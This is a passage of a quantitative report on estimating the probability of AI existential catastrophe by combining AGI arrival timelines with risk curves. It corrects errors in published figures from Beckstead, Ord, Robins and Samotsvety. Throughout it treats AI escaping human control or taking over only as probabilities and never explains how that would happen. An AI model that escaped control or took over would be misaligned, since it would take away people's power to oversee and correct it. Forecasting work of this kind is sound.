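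These calculations hold the risk curve fixed, which may be wrong if the same news affects both the timeline and the risk. Someone who expects AGI sooner because today's language models have improved quickly may also have learned something about how safe those models are. A forecaster who has changed their timeline should at least recheck each bracket's risk before reusing it.

### When years pass without an arrival

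If a date passes and AGI has not arrived, the forecaster sets the probability of all earlier arrivals to zero and scales up the rest so that it adds to 100% again. For a date s, this means dividing every remaining probability, including "never", by 1 − F(s). The new total is

P(C | no arrival by s) = ∫ r(t) f(t) dt ÷ (1 − F(s))

with the integral running from s onwards. This is the mirror image of the date-bounded conditional, which averages the risk over the arrivals before a date.

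In the illustrative timeline, 60% of the probability lies after 2029. If 2030 comes without AGI, the weights of 40%, 12% and 8% become 66.7%, 20% and 13.3%. The steep total is then

66.7% × 28% + 20% × 16% + 13.3% × 15% = 23.9%

so waiting has reduced it from 34% to 24%. The flat total falls only from 56% to 53%. The risks for the later brackets stay as they were, because "the risk if AGI arrives in the 2030s" already assumes that it didn't arrive earlier.

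If the 40% is spread evenly over 2027, 2028 and 2029, the steep total falls gradually, from 34.3% to 31.9% after one year without AGI, 28.6% after two and 23.9% after three. It falls faster each year because each year removes a larger share of the remaining probability.

The forecaster should not lower the estimate now just because it will fall if AGI has not arrived by 2030. There is a 40% chance that AGI arrives before then, in which case the estimate rises to 50%. Otherwise it falls to 23.9%. The average of the two outcomes, 40% × 50% + 60% × 23.9%, is 34.3%, the same as the current estimate. A forecaster who expects their estimate to be lower on average in 2030 should lower it today.

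For someone who thinks late arrival is more dangerous, the overall probability of catastrophe rises as time passes without AGI. The poll respondent sbowman gave risks of 18%, 15%, 35% and 45% for the four arrival brackets from 2025 on. With the illustrative weights, these risks give an overall probability of 21% now and 23% if AGI has not arrived by 2030.

Rescaling accounts only for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet, so it can only push the median later. Forecasters also learn how fast AI is improving, which can move the median earlier. During the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project explains that coding agents had improved faster than expected on tests of how long a task they can complete. Forecasters should therefore revisit their dates every few months and use the rescaling rule to check how much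 the passage of time alone would have changed them.

Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved later since 2022. His median for AGI was 2027 in December 2022 and still 2027 in January 2025, but within a year it moved to 2028, then to the end of 2029, then to December 2030. If someone's probability of catastrophe falls steeply with later arrival dates, a shift like this will lower their overall probability, both because the early dates have passed and because the remaining probability has moved later.

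### When people disagree about whether AGI has arrived

Applying the rescaling rule requires knowing whether AGI has arrived, and people already disagree about that. Growiec and Prettner cite prominent people who argue that AGI is already here but that its transformative effects on the economy are yet to come. If they are right, transformative AI as this report defines it has not yet arrived.

Often the dispute is only about the definition of AGI. Suppose a forecaster with the steep curve decides that today's models count as AGI. The probability of arrival before 2030 becomes 100%, and the total jumps from 34% to 50%, even though the world has not become more dangerous. The mistake is keeping the 50% risk, which the forecaster chose with more capable systems in mind. A forecaster who weakens the definition also has to re-estimate the risks.

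The overall probability shouldn't depend on which milestone the forecaster uses to divide up the future. The forecaster can therefore test the inputs by doing the calculation twice, once for a weak definition of AGI and once for a strong one, with separate dates and risks for each. Each calculation should include any catastrophe that happens without the milestone in its "never" row. If the two totals differ by a lot, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

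Disputes are easier to settle if the forecaster wrote down a test beforehand. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* takes a loosely worded company forecast of "powerful AI", defines the term precisely enough to prove the forecast true or false, and puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027, so defined, at about 6%. The test must also be hard enough to match the level of AI that the risk curve assumes. A system unable to cause a catastrophe could pass all four tests in an older Metaculus question about "weak" AGI, which included the maths section of a school exam and the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

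Sometimes the doubt is about facts. A company might have a system that meets the definition but hasn't released it, or nobody may have run the right tests. The forecaster can then give a probability, a, that AGI has already arrived, and calculate

P(C) = a × r₀ + (1 − a) × (the total if AGI has not arrived)

Here r₀ is the risk that remains if AGI arrived some time ago and no catastrophe has followed so far. It is a little lower than the risk at arrival, because the fastest catastrophes would already have happened. If the risk at arrival was r, and G(s) is the share of catastrophes that come within s years, then

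r₀ = r × (1 − G(s)) ÷ (1 − r × G(s))

If the risk at arrival is 50% and the lag before a catastrophe is exponential with a median of ten years, the remaining risk is 48% after one safe year and 33% after ten. One safe year is therefore very weak evidence that AGI is harmless, unless the forecaster expected any catastrophe to come quickly. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI arrived a year ago, and otherwise uses the steep curve and the illustrative timeline, gets an overall risk of 20% × 48% + 80% × 34% = 37%.

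### Adding an outcome deadline

The totals so far count catastrophes no matter when they happen. If a question has an outcome deadline, the forecaster multiplies each bracket's product by the share of catastrophes that would happen by the deadline, averaged over the arrival dates in that bracket.

An alternative to the exponential lag is Alexander's gap between AGI and the point of no return, which also has a median of ten years but is more spread out. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 75% chance that it is under fifty, whereas under the exponential 97% of catastrophes come within fifty years. The table uses the steep curve and the illustrative timeline, with arrivals spread evenly within each bracket and none after 2100. For Alexander's version, the point of no return is treated as the catastrophe, the gap is assumed to have the same distribution in futures that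 go badly, and his estimates are extended beyond fifty years.

| Outcome deadline | Exponential lag | Lag based on Alexander's gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 34% |
| Start of 2100 | 34% | 27% |
| Start of 2050 | 23% | 19% |

A deadline of 2100 lowers the probability by less than one percentage point with the exponential lag and by about seven with Alexander's longer tail, even though half of the catastrophes come within ten years in both versions. A forecaster who answers questions with deadlines therefore needs to consider slow catastrophes as well as the median lag.

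Each year without AGI leaves less time for a catastrophe before a 2050 deadline, so the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 falls faster than the overall probability. If no catastrophe has happened by the deadline, the 2050 probability reaches zero, even if AGI arrived in 2049 and the danger is at its greatest.

### Other disasters that prevent arrival

A nuclear war or pandemic could end civilisation before anyone builds transformative AI. Whether the forecaster needs to adjust for this depends on how they gave their timeline. If the probability of "never" already includes such disasters, no adjustment is needed. If the timeline assumed that science continues without major disruption, as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecaster should multiply the probability of arrival at each date by the chance that civilisation lasts until then. With a constant yearly risk h, that chance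 is

(1 − h)^n

for an arrival n years from now. The probability removed from the arrival dates goes to "never".

The adjustment is usually small. McAleese's figures for human-made dangers other than AI, taken from Toby Ord, imply a risk of about 0.08% a year. With h rounded up to 0.1%, the illustrative timeline loses about 1.1 percentage points of arrival probability, mostly from the later brackets. The steep total falls by 0.2 points and the flat total by 0.5. Even an extremely high yearly risk of 1% would lower these totals by only about two and five points, respectively. Later timelines lose more because there is more time for something else to go wrong first.

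The total is lower only because another disaster strikes before AI arrives in some futures, so the drop isn't good news. In the example with a 0.1% yearly risk, the probability of an AI catastrophe falls by 0.2 percentage points, but the disasters that prevent AI from arriving add 1.1 points to the probability of any existential catastrophe. A forecaster who wants that overall probability should report the probabilities of an AI catastrophe and of an earlier disaster separately, then add them.

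Most disasters would delay AI without preventing it. A war that destroys chip factories might move some probability from the 2030s to the 2040s, and the forecaster can adjust the weights directly. The risks assigned to arrival in the 2040s may also need to change if a larger share of those scenarios now follows a war.

### A table to copy

The inputs below combine an early or late timeline with a steep or flat curve. The early timeline is the illustrative one. The late timeline is Lifland's from 2022, without the bracket that ended in 2024 and with the remaining probabilities rescaled and rounded to add up to 100%.

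| Arrival of AGI | Early timeline | Late timeline | Steep curve | Flat curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By end of 2029 | 40% | 8% | 50% | 60% |
| 2030–2039 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2059 | 12% | 25% | 16% | 50% |
| 2060 or later | 8% | 39% | 15% | 45% |

Readers can use their own numbers by replacing one timeline column and one curve column, multiplying the two row by row and adding the products. Including a 10% chance that AGI never arrives, taken proportionally from all four brackets, multiplies each of these totals by 0.9. To update the result if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the reader drops the first row and divides the sum of the remaining products by the combined probability of the remaining rows and any chance of "never".

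The choice of curve affects the total more than the choice of timeline here, mainly because the risks on Lifland's curve are generally higher than those on the Metaculus curve. Lifland's lowest risk, 45%, is close to the highest Metaculus risk, so Lifland's curve gives a higher total on any timeline that includes much probability after 2030. The Metaculus curve is steeper, so its total changes more when the timeline changes, by about 13 percentage points compared with 5 for Lifland's.

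| Timeline and curve | Overall probability | With a 10% chance of "never" | If 2030 comes without AGI (no chance of "never") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, steep | 34% | 31% | 24% |
| Early, flat | 56% | 50% | 53% |
| Late, steep | 22% | 20% | 19% |
| Late, flat | 50% | 45% | 49% |

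## Using a “by 2070” figure with a different timeline

A forecaster who switches timelines needs to know the risk for each arrival period, but many published estimates give only a single risk for any arrival before a certain date. One estimate from 2022 came with enough detail to show how much a reader can recover about the risk in each period.

### The Future Fund's numbers

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would improve its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, gave three probabilities for entrants to challenge. He put the chance of AGI at 20% by 1 January 2043 and 60% by 1 January 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, he put the chance that humanity would lose control of it and either go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential at 15%. FTX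 filed for bankruptcy before the competition was due to close, and the fund's staff resigned.

Beckstead counted AGI as developed once AI could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or once AI had transformed the world about as much as that would. This definition is close to that of transformative AI. The 15% covers only loss of control. Beckstead also warned in the announcement that people with the best AI might seize lasting power over everyone else, but gave no probability for that. According to a reply to a commenter, the dates are not conditional on AI avoiding slowdowns from policy or conflict, so they need no adjustment for slowdowns.

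None of the three numbers is the probability of AGI by 2070, which a reader needs in order to remove the condition from the 15%. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated it by assuming that the probability rises in a straight line from 2043 to 2100. The year 2070 is 27 years into that 57-year period, so

F(2070) = 20% + (27 ÷ 57) × 40% = 38.95%

and 15% × 38.95% is about 5.8%.

A straight line adds the same number of percentage points each year. As fewer futures remain without AGI, the yearly chance of arrival in those that do has to rise, from about 0.9% in 2043 to about 1.8% by 2100. The usual alternative is a constant yearly hazard, which keeps that chance the same throughout. Beckstead's numbers leave 80% of futures without AGI in 2043 and 40% in 2100, so the share halves in 57 years, and

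F(2070) = 1 − 80% × 2^(−27 ÷ 57) = 42.4%

which gives 6.4% instead of 5.8%.

Beckstead also described his distribution as roughly a trapezoid from 2022 to 2100, with about twice as much density at the start as at the end, followed by a long tail. If the trapezoid contains 60% of the probability, about 41% falls before 2070, which gives a result of 6.2%. It also gives almost exactly 20% by 2043, as it should. This version is closest to what Beckstead believed, but the choice hardly matters because all three results are within 0.6 percentage points of each other.

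The Forecasting Research Institute lists the 5.8% with the year 2070, next to Carlsmith's 5%, but the two figures measure different things. Carlsmith's counts only catastrophes that happen by 2070. The 5.8% is for Beckstead's question, which only requires AGI to arrive by then, so a catastrophe in 2090 would still count. If the risk is the same for every arrival date and the median lag between AGI and catastrophe is ten years, about 1.7 of the 6.2 points come from catastrophes after 2070.

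A commenter on the announcement made the same comparison in the other direction, dividing Carlsmith's overall estimate, which he had raised to above 10%, by his 65% for the first premise. The result is more than 15%, which seems to match Beckstead's figure. But Carlsmith's 65% is for the feasibility of APS systems, not the arrival of AGI, and the two catastrophe questions have different deadlines.

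### Arrivals after 2070

The straight line puts about 21 percentage points of Beckstead's probability between 2070 and 2100. Another 40 points cover arrivals after 2100 and futures where AGI never comes. He gave no risk estimate for any of these cases, so the 5.8% is only the part of the total risk that comes from arrivals before 2070.

A reader can still try several values for the missing risk to see how much it matters. The last column below assumes that half of the final 40 points are arrivals after 2100, with the same risk as arrivals from 2070 to 2100, and that the other half are “never”.

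| Risk if AGI arrives after 2070 | Arrivals by 2100, straight line | Arrivals by 2100, constant hazard | Arrivals at any date, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.8% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| 30% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 18.2% |

If a forecaster assumes that later arrival is never more dangerous than earlier arrival, the risk given arrival after 2070 is at most 15%, the average for arrivals before then. The total risk of catastrophe from arrivals by 2100 is then between 5.8% and 9%. Without that assumption, the total could be as high as 27%, if every arrival between 2070 and 2100 ended in catastrophe.

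Beckstead's reasons AGI might not arrive by 2100 were shortages of data or hardware, technological stagnation, and difficulties he hadn't thought of. He didn't say how much of the remaining probability was for AGI never arriving. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually and the risk of catastrophe is 15% whenever it arrives, the overall probability of catastrophe is also 15%, more than double the figure from the published conversion.

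Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a smaller contest the following year. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, describe it as the “spiritual successor” to the Future Fund's. One question was about the probability of AGI by 2043. The other was about the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, still conditional on AGI being developed by 2070. The contest dropped the question about 2100, and each essay had to address only one of the two questions. An entrant could therefore give a risk for AGI by 2070 without saying when before 2070 it was likely to arrive.

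The judges' own answers leave the same gap. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported that they ranged from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to 50% for catastrophe given AGI by 2070. Extending the first range with a constant hazard gives about 22% to 76% for AGI by 2070. If the lowest answers to both questions came from the same judge, they would imply about a 1% probability of AGI by 2070 followed by catastrophe. The highest answers would imply 38% if they came from the same judge. The published ranges don't show who gave which answers, though, and the judge who expected AGI soonest may have given the lowest probability of catastrophe, which would imply about 4%.

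### The timeline inside the figure

The 15% is also an average weighted by its author's timeline, as is any probability conditional on arrival by a given date, and extra assumptions about late arrivals can't fix this. In Beckstead's trapezoid, only about 7 of the 41 percentage points of probability before 2070 fall before 2030. Someone who now gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 would be using an average that mostly describes arrivals in the 2040s and 2050s.

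The size of this effect depends on the risk curve. The table below uses the curve from Metaculus with two timelines, Lifland's from September 2022 (posted as elifland) and the illustrative newer one.

| Arrival of AGI | Risk | Lifland's 2022 timeline | Product | Newer timeline | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 50% | 9% | 4.5% | 40% | 20.0% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 28% | 7.8% | 40% | 11.2% |
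| 2040–2059 | 16% | 25% | 4.0% | 12% | 1.9% |
| Total before 2060 | | 62% | 16.3% | 92% | 33.1% |

The risk given arrival by 2060 is 16.3 ÷ 62, or about 26%, on the 2022 timeline and 33.1 ÷ 92, or about 36%, on the newer one. The two forecasters' answers differ by ten percentage points even though they agree on how dangerous AGI would be for any given arrival year.

Suppose the first forecaster had published only the 26%. A reader in 2026 who accepts it, and who thinks AGI has a 92% chance of arriving by 2060, would naturally multiply the two and get 24%, but the correct figure is 33%. The multiplication accounts for AGI being more likely to arrive by 2060 but not for its arriving earlier within that period. In this example, the earlier arrival adds slightly more risk than the higher chance of arrival.

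The error is much smaller with a flatter curve. Lifland's own risks, which fall only from 65% to 45%, give 54% for arrival by 2060 on his 2022 timeline and 57% on the newer one. A completely flat curve gives no error, so before reusing an old conditional figure, it is worth checking whether its author thought the arrival date mattered.

An overall probability of catastrophe also depends on when the people estimating it expect AGI to arrive. Greg Colbourn's *AGI x-risk timelines* (2022) discusses a survey of people working on AI risk, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI systems not doing what their deployers wanted was 30%. Colbourn was interested in AGI within ten years, and noted in a footnote that the survey “implicitly incorporates time to AGI”. The respondents presumably expected AGI to take much longer, so he inferred that they would give a higher risk if told to assume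 it would arrive within ten years.

That inference is right for anyone who thinks early arrival is more dangerous. A forecaster with the Metaculus curve and Lifland's 2022 timeline would put the overall risk at 22%, but at about 42% given AGI within ten years of the start of 2022. The inference fails for people who think late arrival is worse, as a few respondents to Lifland's poll did. As Colbourn quotes it, the survey question didn't assume that AGI arrives at all, so the 30% also accounts for the possibility that it never does.

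Colbourn suggested asking people for the year by which they give AGI a 10% chance, and then for the probability of doom if it arrives that year. In a comment months before Lifland's poll, he also proposed a fuller version, with a risk for every arrival year that accounts for expected progress in alignment. The two-question version is easier to answer, but it measures only the early end of the risk curve. On the newer timeline, the 10% point comes in late 2027. The Metaculus risk for arrival at that date is 50%, compared with an overall probability of 34%. In January 2026, Colbourn updated his post to say that the 10% year was now 2026.

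Some readers of the Future Fund's announcement wanted to remove the timeline from the question. One thought it would be much easier to argue for a risk above 35% “as things stand”, meaning with no further progress in alignment or governance. Another asked whether that meant assuming AGI was invented tomorrow, and doubted that such a prediction would be useful. It would be useful as one point on the risk curve, but it can't replace the 15%, because Beckstead's answer had to allow for up to 47 years of safety research.

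### Borrowing the shape of a curve

If an author has published only a conditional probability with a date bound, such as "by 2070", a reader can convert it to another timeline using the shape of someone else's risk curve. The reader calculates the probability that this curve gives on the original author's timeline, scales the curve so that the result matches the published figure, and then applies the scaled curve to the new timeline.

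For Beckstead, the trapezoid puts 7.1 points of probability before 2030, 9.6 in the 2030s, 17.1 from 2040 to 2059 and 7.6 in the 2060s. With those weights the Metaculus curve gives an average risk of 24.4% for arrival by 2070. To bring that down to 15%, the reader multiplies every risk on the curve by 15 ÷ 24.4, or about 0.61. The risks become 31%, 17%, 10% and 9%, and on the newer timeline the overall probability is

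40% × 31% + 40% × 17% + 12% × 10% + 8% × 9% = 21%

Other shapes give other answers. The last row uses the curve of the poll respondent sbowman, who thought late arrival was more dangerous.

| Shape, scaled to Beckstead's 15% | Risk if AGI arrives before 2030 | Risk if it arrives in 2060 or later | Overall probability, newer timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Lifland | 17% | 13% | 16% |
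| Metaculus | 31% | 9% | 21% |
| sbowman | 9% | 23% | 11% |

All four curves are consistent with everything Beckstead published, and they give overall probabilities from 11% to 21%. A more extreme curve could widen that range. If nearly all the danger came from early arrivals, the risk from an arrival before 2030 could be as high as 87% and the average up to 2070 would still be 15%. The method therefore works best for estimating a range, and a reader who reports a single number from it should say which curve they used.

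Scaling also assumes that people who disagree about the level of risk agree about how quickly it changes. Lifland's poll gives little support for this assumption, since some of the most worried respondents and some of the least worried had nearly flat curves.

A "by 2070" figure can go out of date even if the reader keeps the same timeline. Beckstead's trapezoid includes about a 4% chance that AGI arrives before 2027. On the scaled Metaculus curve, arrivals that early are among the most dangerous. If 2027 begins without AGI, removing those arrivals lowers the risk given arrival by 2070 from 15% to about 13%, even without new evidence about safety.

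### When “not by 2040” becomes “never”

A cut-off date can also lead forecasters to ignore the risk from later arrivals. If AGI has an 85% chance of arriving by 2040, the other 15% still carries risk, because AGI could arrive in 2041. With Lifland's 2022 timeline and risks, arrivals before 2040 account for 21 of the 50 percentage points of overall risk, so stopping there would miss 29 points. With the Metaculus curve, it would miss 10 points out of 22.

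An estimate by the blogger Liam Robins looks at first like an example of this mistake. In June 2025 he put his p(doom) at 2.76%, after working through eleven claims that, if true, would each be some reason to expect no doom. The claims come from Liron Shapira, host of the show *Doom Debates*, who calls them stops on a “doom train”. Someone who accepts a claim gets off at that stop. The first claim is that AGI isn't coming soon. Robins took “soon” to mean by 2040 and gave the claim a 15% chance.

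Robins's estimate includes two routes to doom, both starting from his 85% chance of AGI by 2040. He was almost certain that AI would then go far beyond human ability, which leaves about 84%. In 23% of all futures, this AI is a physical threat, doesn't become moral by being intelligent, tries to conquer the universe, and resists all attempts to align it. He thought people would fail to stop it in 80% of those cases, and that it would almost never spare them, so this route contributes about 18.5%. In the other 61%, the AI is harmless or aligned, but Robins still saw a 20% chance of things going badly, which adds about 12%. The total is just under 31%.

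Robins then multiplied this probability by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters thought the risk was low, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed unworried. The result was the 2.76%. He called these multipliers Bayes factors, but Bayes factors should multiply the odds, not the probability. Doing that would have given 3.8%.

Robins concluded that there was a 2.76% chance of AI dooming humanity by 2040. A future in which AGI arrives in 2045 rightly contributes nothing to that figure, so he did not mishandle the dates by treating "not by 2040" as "never". Anyone who quotes the 2.76% as his overall p(doom), without the date, does make that mistake, because they count the risk from AGI arriving after 2040 as zero.

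The figure doesn't quite fit the 2040 deadline either. Robins thought a long gap between AGI and superintelligence was plausible, but said it would affect only when doom came, not how likely it was. His total would therefore include a catastrophe in 2055 that followed AGI in 2039. He calculated the chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and doom follows at any time, which is the same kind of number as the 5.8% for the Future Fund.

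The distinction gets lost in conversation. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a debate between Shapira and Robins, the two men treat the 15% as a way off the train, perhaps because of another slump in AI progress, and move on to the next stop. Neither asks what happens if AGI arrives after 2040. Shapira does warn that the stops aren't independent and that multiplying them is “fraught with peril”. Arrival after 2040, for example, could change the answers at several later stops.

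Leaving out arrivals after 2040 makes little difference in this case. If AGI is certain to arrive eventually and is just as dangerous after 2040, the overall probability is 2.76% divided by 85%, or about 3.2%. If later arrival is safer, the overall probability is between 2.76% and 3.2%. The correction to the Bayes factors is larger.

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) lowered his probability that AGI won't arrive by 2040 from 15% to 5%. Before any adjustment for other people's views, his P(doom) rose from 37.5%, the corrected figure for 2025, to 42.2%. Dividing each figure by the chance of AGI by 2040 gives his risk if AGI arrives by then, which was 44.2% in 2025 and 44.4% in 2026, so nearly all of the increase came from the timeline. He had also become less confident that intelligence leads to morality and more confident that people could stop a dangerous AI, but those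 changes almost cancelled out.

To reach the 17.42%, Robins dropped the old multipliers and gave 60% of the weight to a group of superforecasters, whose median probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.88%. He compares this figure with his own “P(doom by 2050)”, but his calculation still requires AGI to arrive by 2040 and sets no deadline for doom. The superforecasters' 2.4% figure for 2100 is a closer match, and using it would raise his result to 18.3%.

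## Multiplying by timelines twice

Beckstead's 15% is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, so the overall probability is 15% multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives by then. Multiplying a figure that is already an overall probability by that chance counts the timeline twice.

Let U be an expert's overall probability of catastrophe, F the same expert's probability of arrival, and R the risk given arrival. If catastrophe can't happen without arrival, then

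U = F × R

A modeller who accepts the expert's R but has a different probability of arrival, F′, should calculate F′ × R. A modeller who mistakes U for the conditional risk will instead calculate

F′ × U = F′ × F × R

which is too small by a factor of F. In relative terms, the size of the error depends on the expert's timeline and not on the modeller's.

Suppose an expert gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it does. The expert's overall probability of catastrophe is then 60% × 20% = 12%. A modeller who agrees about the 20% but gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving should get 80% × 20% = 16%. Multiplying the expert's 12% by 80% instead gives 9.6%, which is lower than the expert's figure even though the modeller thinks AGI is more likely.

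Clear published examples of this multiplication are hard to find. Carlsmith, McAleese, and Growiec and Prettner all avoid it in their models. The confusion behind it does appear in print, when an author treats an overall probability and a conditional one as the same kind of number. The multiplication is probably more common in informal calculations, when someone takes a p(doom) from one website and a timeline from another.

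### How much the second discount removes

A recent timeline shows how the error depends on the horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey counted AGI as having arrived once most of the institute's panel agreed that it existed. To qualify, AGI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does arrive before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

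Multiplying those three figures by 80% gives overall arrival probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. These are approximate because the medians may come from different people. The table assumes that the risk is 20% whenever AGI arrives, and counts catastrophes at any time after it arrives.

| AGI arrives by | Probability of arrival | Probability of arrival and catastrophe | After multiplying by arrival again | Share lost |
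|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 4% | 0.8% | 80% |
| 2050 | 40% | 8% | 3.2% | 60% |
| 2065 | 60% | 12% | 7.2% | 40% |
| 2100 | 80% | 16% | 12.8% | 20% |

Counting the timeline twice understates the risk by a share of 1 − F. That share is only 2% for someone who is 98% sure of arrival, but 80% for someone using the 2039 horizon. In percentage points, the loss is R × F × (1 − F), which is largest when F is 50%. If R is 20%, the loss can't exceed 5 points, so a double-counted total for a short horizon can look only slightly too low even though most of the risk is missing.

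### Dividing by the expert's own timeline

The repair is to remove the expert's timeline before applying a new one:

U′ = U × F′ ÷ F

For the expert with 12% overall and a 60% chance of arrival, this gives 12% × 80% ÷ 60% = 16%.

Some authors publish F without drawing attention to it. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, an early draft of a reference page, reproduces an older forecast by Peter Wildeford that divides the century's possible outcomes into thirteen scenarios. In one of them, with a probability of 22%, nobody develops very capable AI and humanity survives. The scenarios with very capable AI total about 78%, and those in which it leads to existential catastrophe total about 25%. Dividing 25% by 78% gives a risk of 32% given arrival this century, so a reader who is 90% sure of arrival would get 29%. Seven of Wildeford's 25 percentage points come from a future in which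 AI is broadly aligned but people use it to abuse animals or digital minds, so a reader interested only in loss of control should subtract them before dividing.

Many experts state an overall probability of catastrophe, U, but no timeline, so we don't know the F to divide by. The expert's F can't be more than 100%, and it can't be less than U, because the overall probability of catastrophe can't exceed the probability of arrival. The converted figure must therefore lie between F′ × U and F′. If U is 10% and F′ is 80%, the range is 8% to 80%. The double-counted answer is the bottom of this range, and is correct only if the expert was certain that AGI would arrive. If the expert probably gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving, the converted figure probably lies between 8% and 16%.

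The repair also fails if U and F have different horizons. The forecaster in the first worked example had an overall risk of 22% with no deadline, a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2035, and a 90% chance of arrival at some point. The right divisor is 90%, which gives 24.4%. Dividing by 30% gives 73%, even though this forecaster put the risk at no more than 40% for any arrival date.

Even with matching horizons, the repair assumes that the average risk given arrival stays the same when the timeline changes. But that average depends on its author's timeline, as a "by 2070" figure does. With the steep risk curve from Metaculus, the overall probability was 22% on Lifland's 2022 timeline and 34% on the newer one. Arrival is certain on both timelines, so F and F′ are both 100% and the repair would leave the probability at 22%.

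### Ord's 10%

Toby Ord's widely quoted estimate of a 10% chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe already includes the probability that advanced AI arrives. In the March 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he splits it into a chance of about 50% that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity survives that transition while still in charge of the future. The risk given arrival is therefore 20%, and 50% × 20% = 10%.

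A reader who now gives such a system an 80% chance of arriving this century should get a 16% risk of catastrophe. Multiplying Ord's 10% by 80% gives half that, 8%, because the 10% already includes his 50% chance of arrival. The panel's 80% for AGI isn't a perfect replacement for Ord's 50%, since a system could meet the panel's definition without being more intelligent than humanity.

The dates also differ slightly. In the interview, Ord speaks of both "this century" and "the next 100 years", and the Forecasting Research Institute records his deadline as 2120. But his figure needs little adjustment for any delay before the worst consequences, because he dates a catastrophe from the point of no return. If humanity lost control in 2095, that would count even if the worst consequences came in 2130.

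Ord based the 50% on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys in which AI experts and the public both gave about that figure. For the 20%, he pointed out that people trying to align AI were finding it extremely difficult. He offered the 10% as an order-of-magnitude estimate and said that 2% would not be very different. Double counting halves the estimate. That error is smaller than the uncertainty Ord accepts, but it always lowers the estimate and is easy to avoid.

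McAleese considered the 10% reasonable on the assumption that superintelligence has a high probability of being created this century. But Ord's 10% combines only a 50% chance of arrival with a 20% risk given arrival. With a 90% chance of arrival, the total would be 18%. McAleese also used the 10% as a lower limit when estimating the risk if someone built superintelligence in 2022. That estimate assumes arrival, so Ord's comparable figure was the 20%. The mistake has little practical effect because McAleese settled on 50%, well above both 10% and 20%.

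AI Impacts lists both of Ord's figures in the same column and describes the 10% as the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 and the 20% as the risk if something more intelligent than people is created this century. Someone who copied the column without these descriptions would have two estimates from Ord that seem to contradict each other.

### Samotsvety's share of risk from takeover

In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety published conditional and overall estimates of AI risk. Lifland had founded the group with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, and most of its members had very strong records on public forecasting sites. Eleven members answered five questions. Two of the questions came from a reader of Lifland's review of *What We Owe the Future* and three from the FTX Foundation, so they aren't worded consistently.

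| Question | Group forecast | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% |

A reader with a different timeline should multiply the 38% by their own probability of AGI by 2070. The forecasters' 25% already accounts for the chance that the technology doesn't arrive by 2100, so multiplying it by a probability of arrival would count that chance twice. The error would be modest at the forecasters' own 81% probability of arrival, since 81% × 25% is about 20%.

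The newsletter Future Matters originally compared the 25% with the 38% and concluded that takeover made up roughly two thirds of the group's overall AI risk. Lifland pointed out in a comment that the 25% was lower partly because it included the chance that transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2100, while the 38% assumed AGI by 2070. He divided the 25% by the 81% to get a takeover risk of 31% conditional on transformative AI, then divided that by the 38% to get a share of about 82% (81% without intermediate rounding). The newsletter's editors agreed and changed the text to "roughly four fifths".

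Lifland's version is much better, but it still combines questions with different dates and conditions. The 31% is the chance of a takeover by 2100 given arrival by 2100, while the 38% is the chance of a catastrophe at any time given arrival by 2070. Dividing one by the other gives the right share if the takeover risk is the same for every arrival date and every takeover happens before 2100.

The share of the 38% is higher if some takeovers happen after 2100. Suppose arrivals are spread evenly over the 20 years covered by the group's 32%, and then evenly over the remaining years to 2100. Suppose also that the median lag between arrival and takeover is ten years. About 86% of the takeovers would then happen before 2100. Dividing the 31% by 86% gives an eventual takeover risk of 36%, which is 95% of the 38%.

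The results also depend on which arrival probability is used. The 38% is about AGI, which the FTX Foundation defined by its effect on the world, and the group gave AGI by 2100 a probability of 73%. Dividing by 73% instead of 81% gives a takeover risk of 34% and a share of 90%. But the 73% includes the possibility that a disaster prevents AGI from arriving, while the takeover question is conditional on no such disaster happening. The 81% is conditional on a similar assumption, so it is a better match in this respect.

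| Calculation | Takeover risk given arrival | Share of the 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Original newsletter, no division | 25% | 66% |
| Lifland, dividing by 81% | 31% | 81% |
| Dividing by 73% | 34% | 90% |
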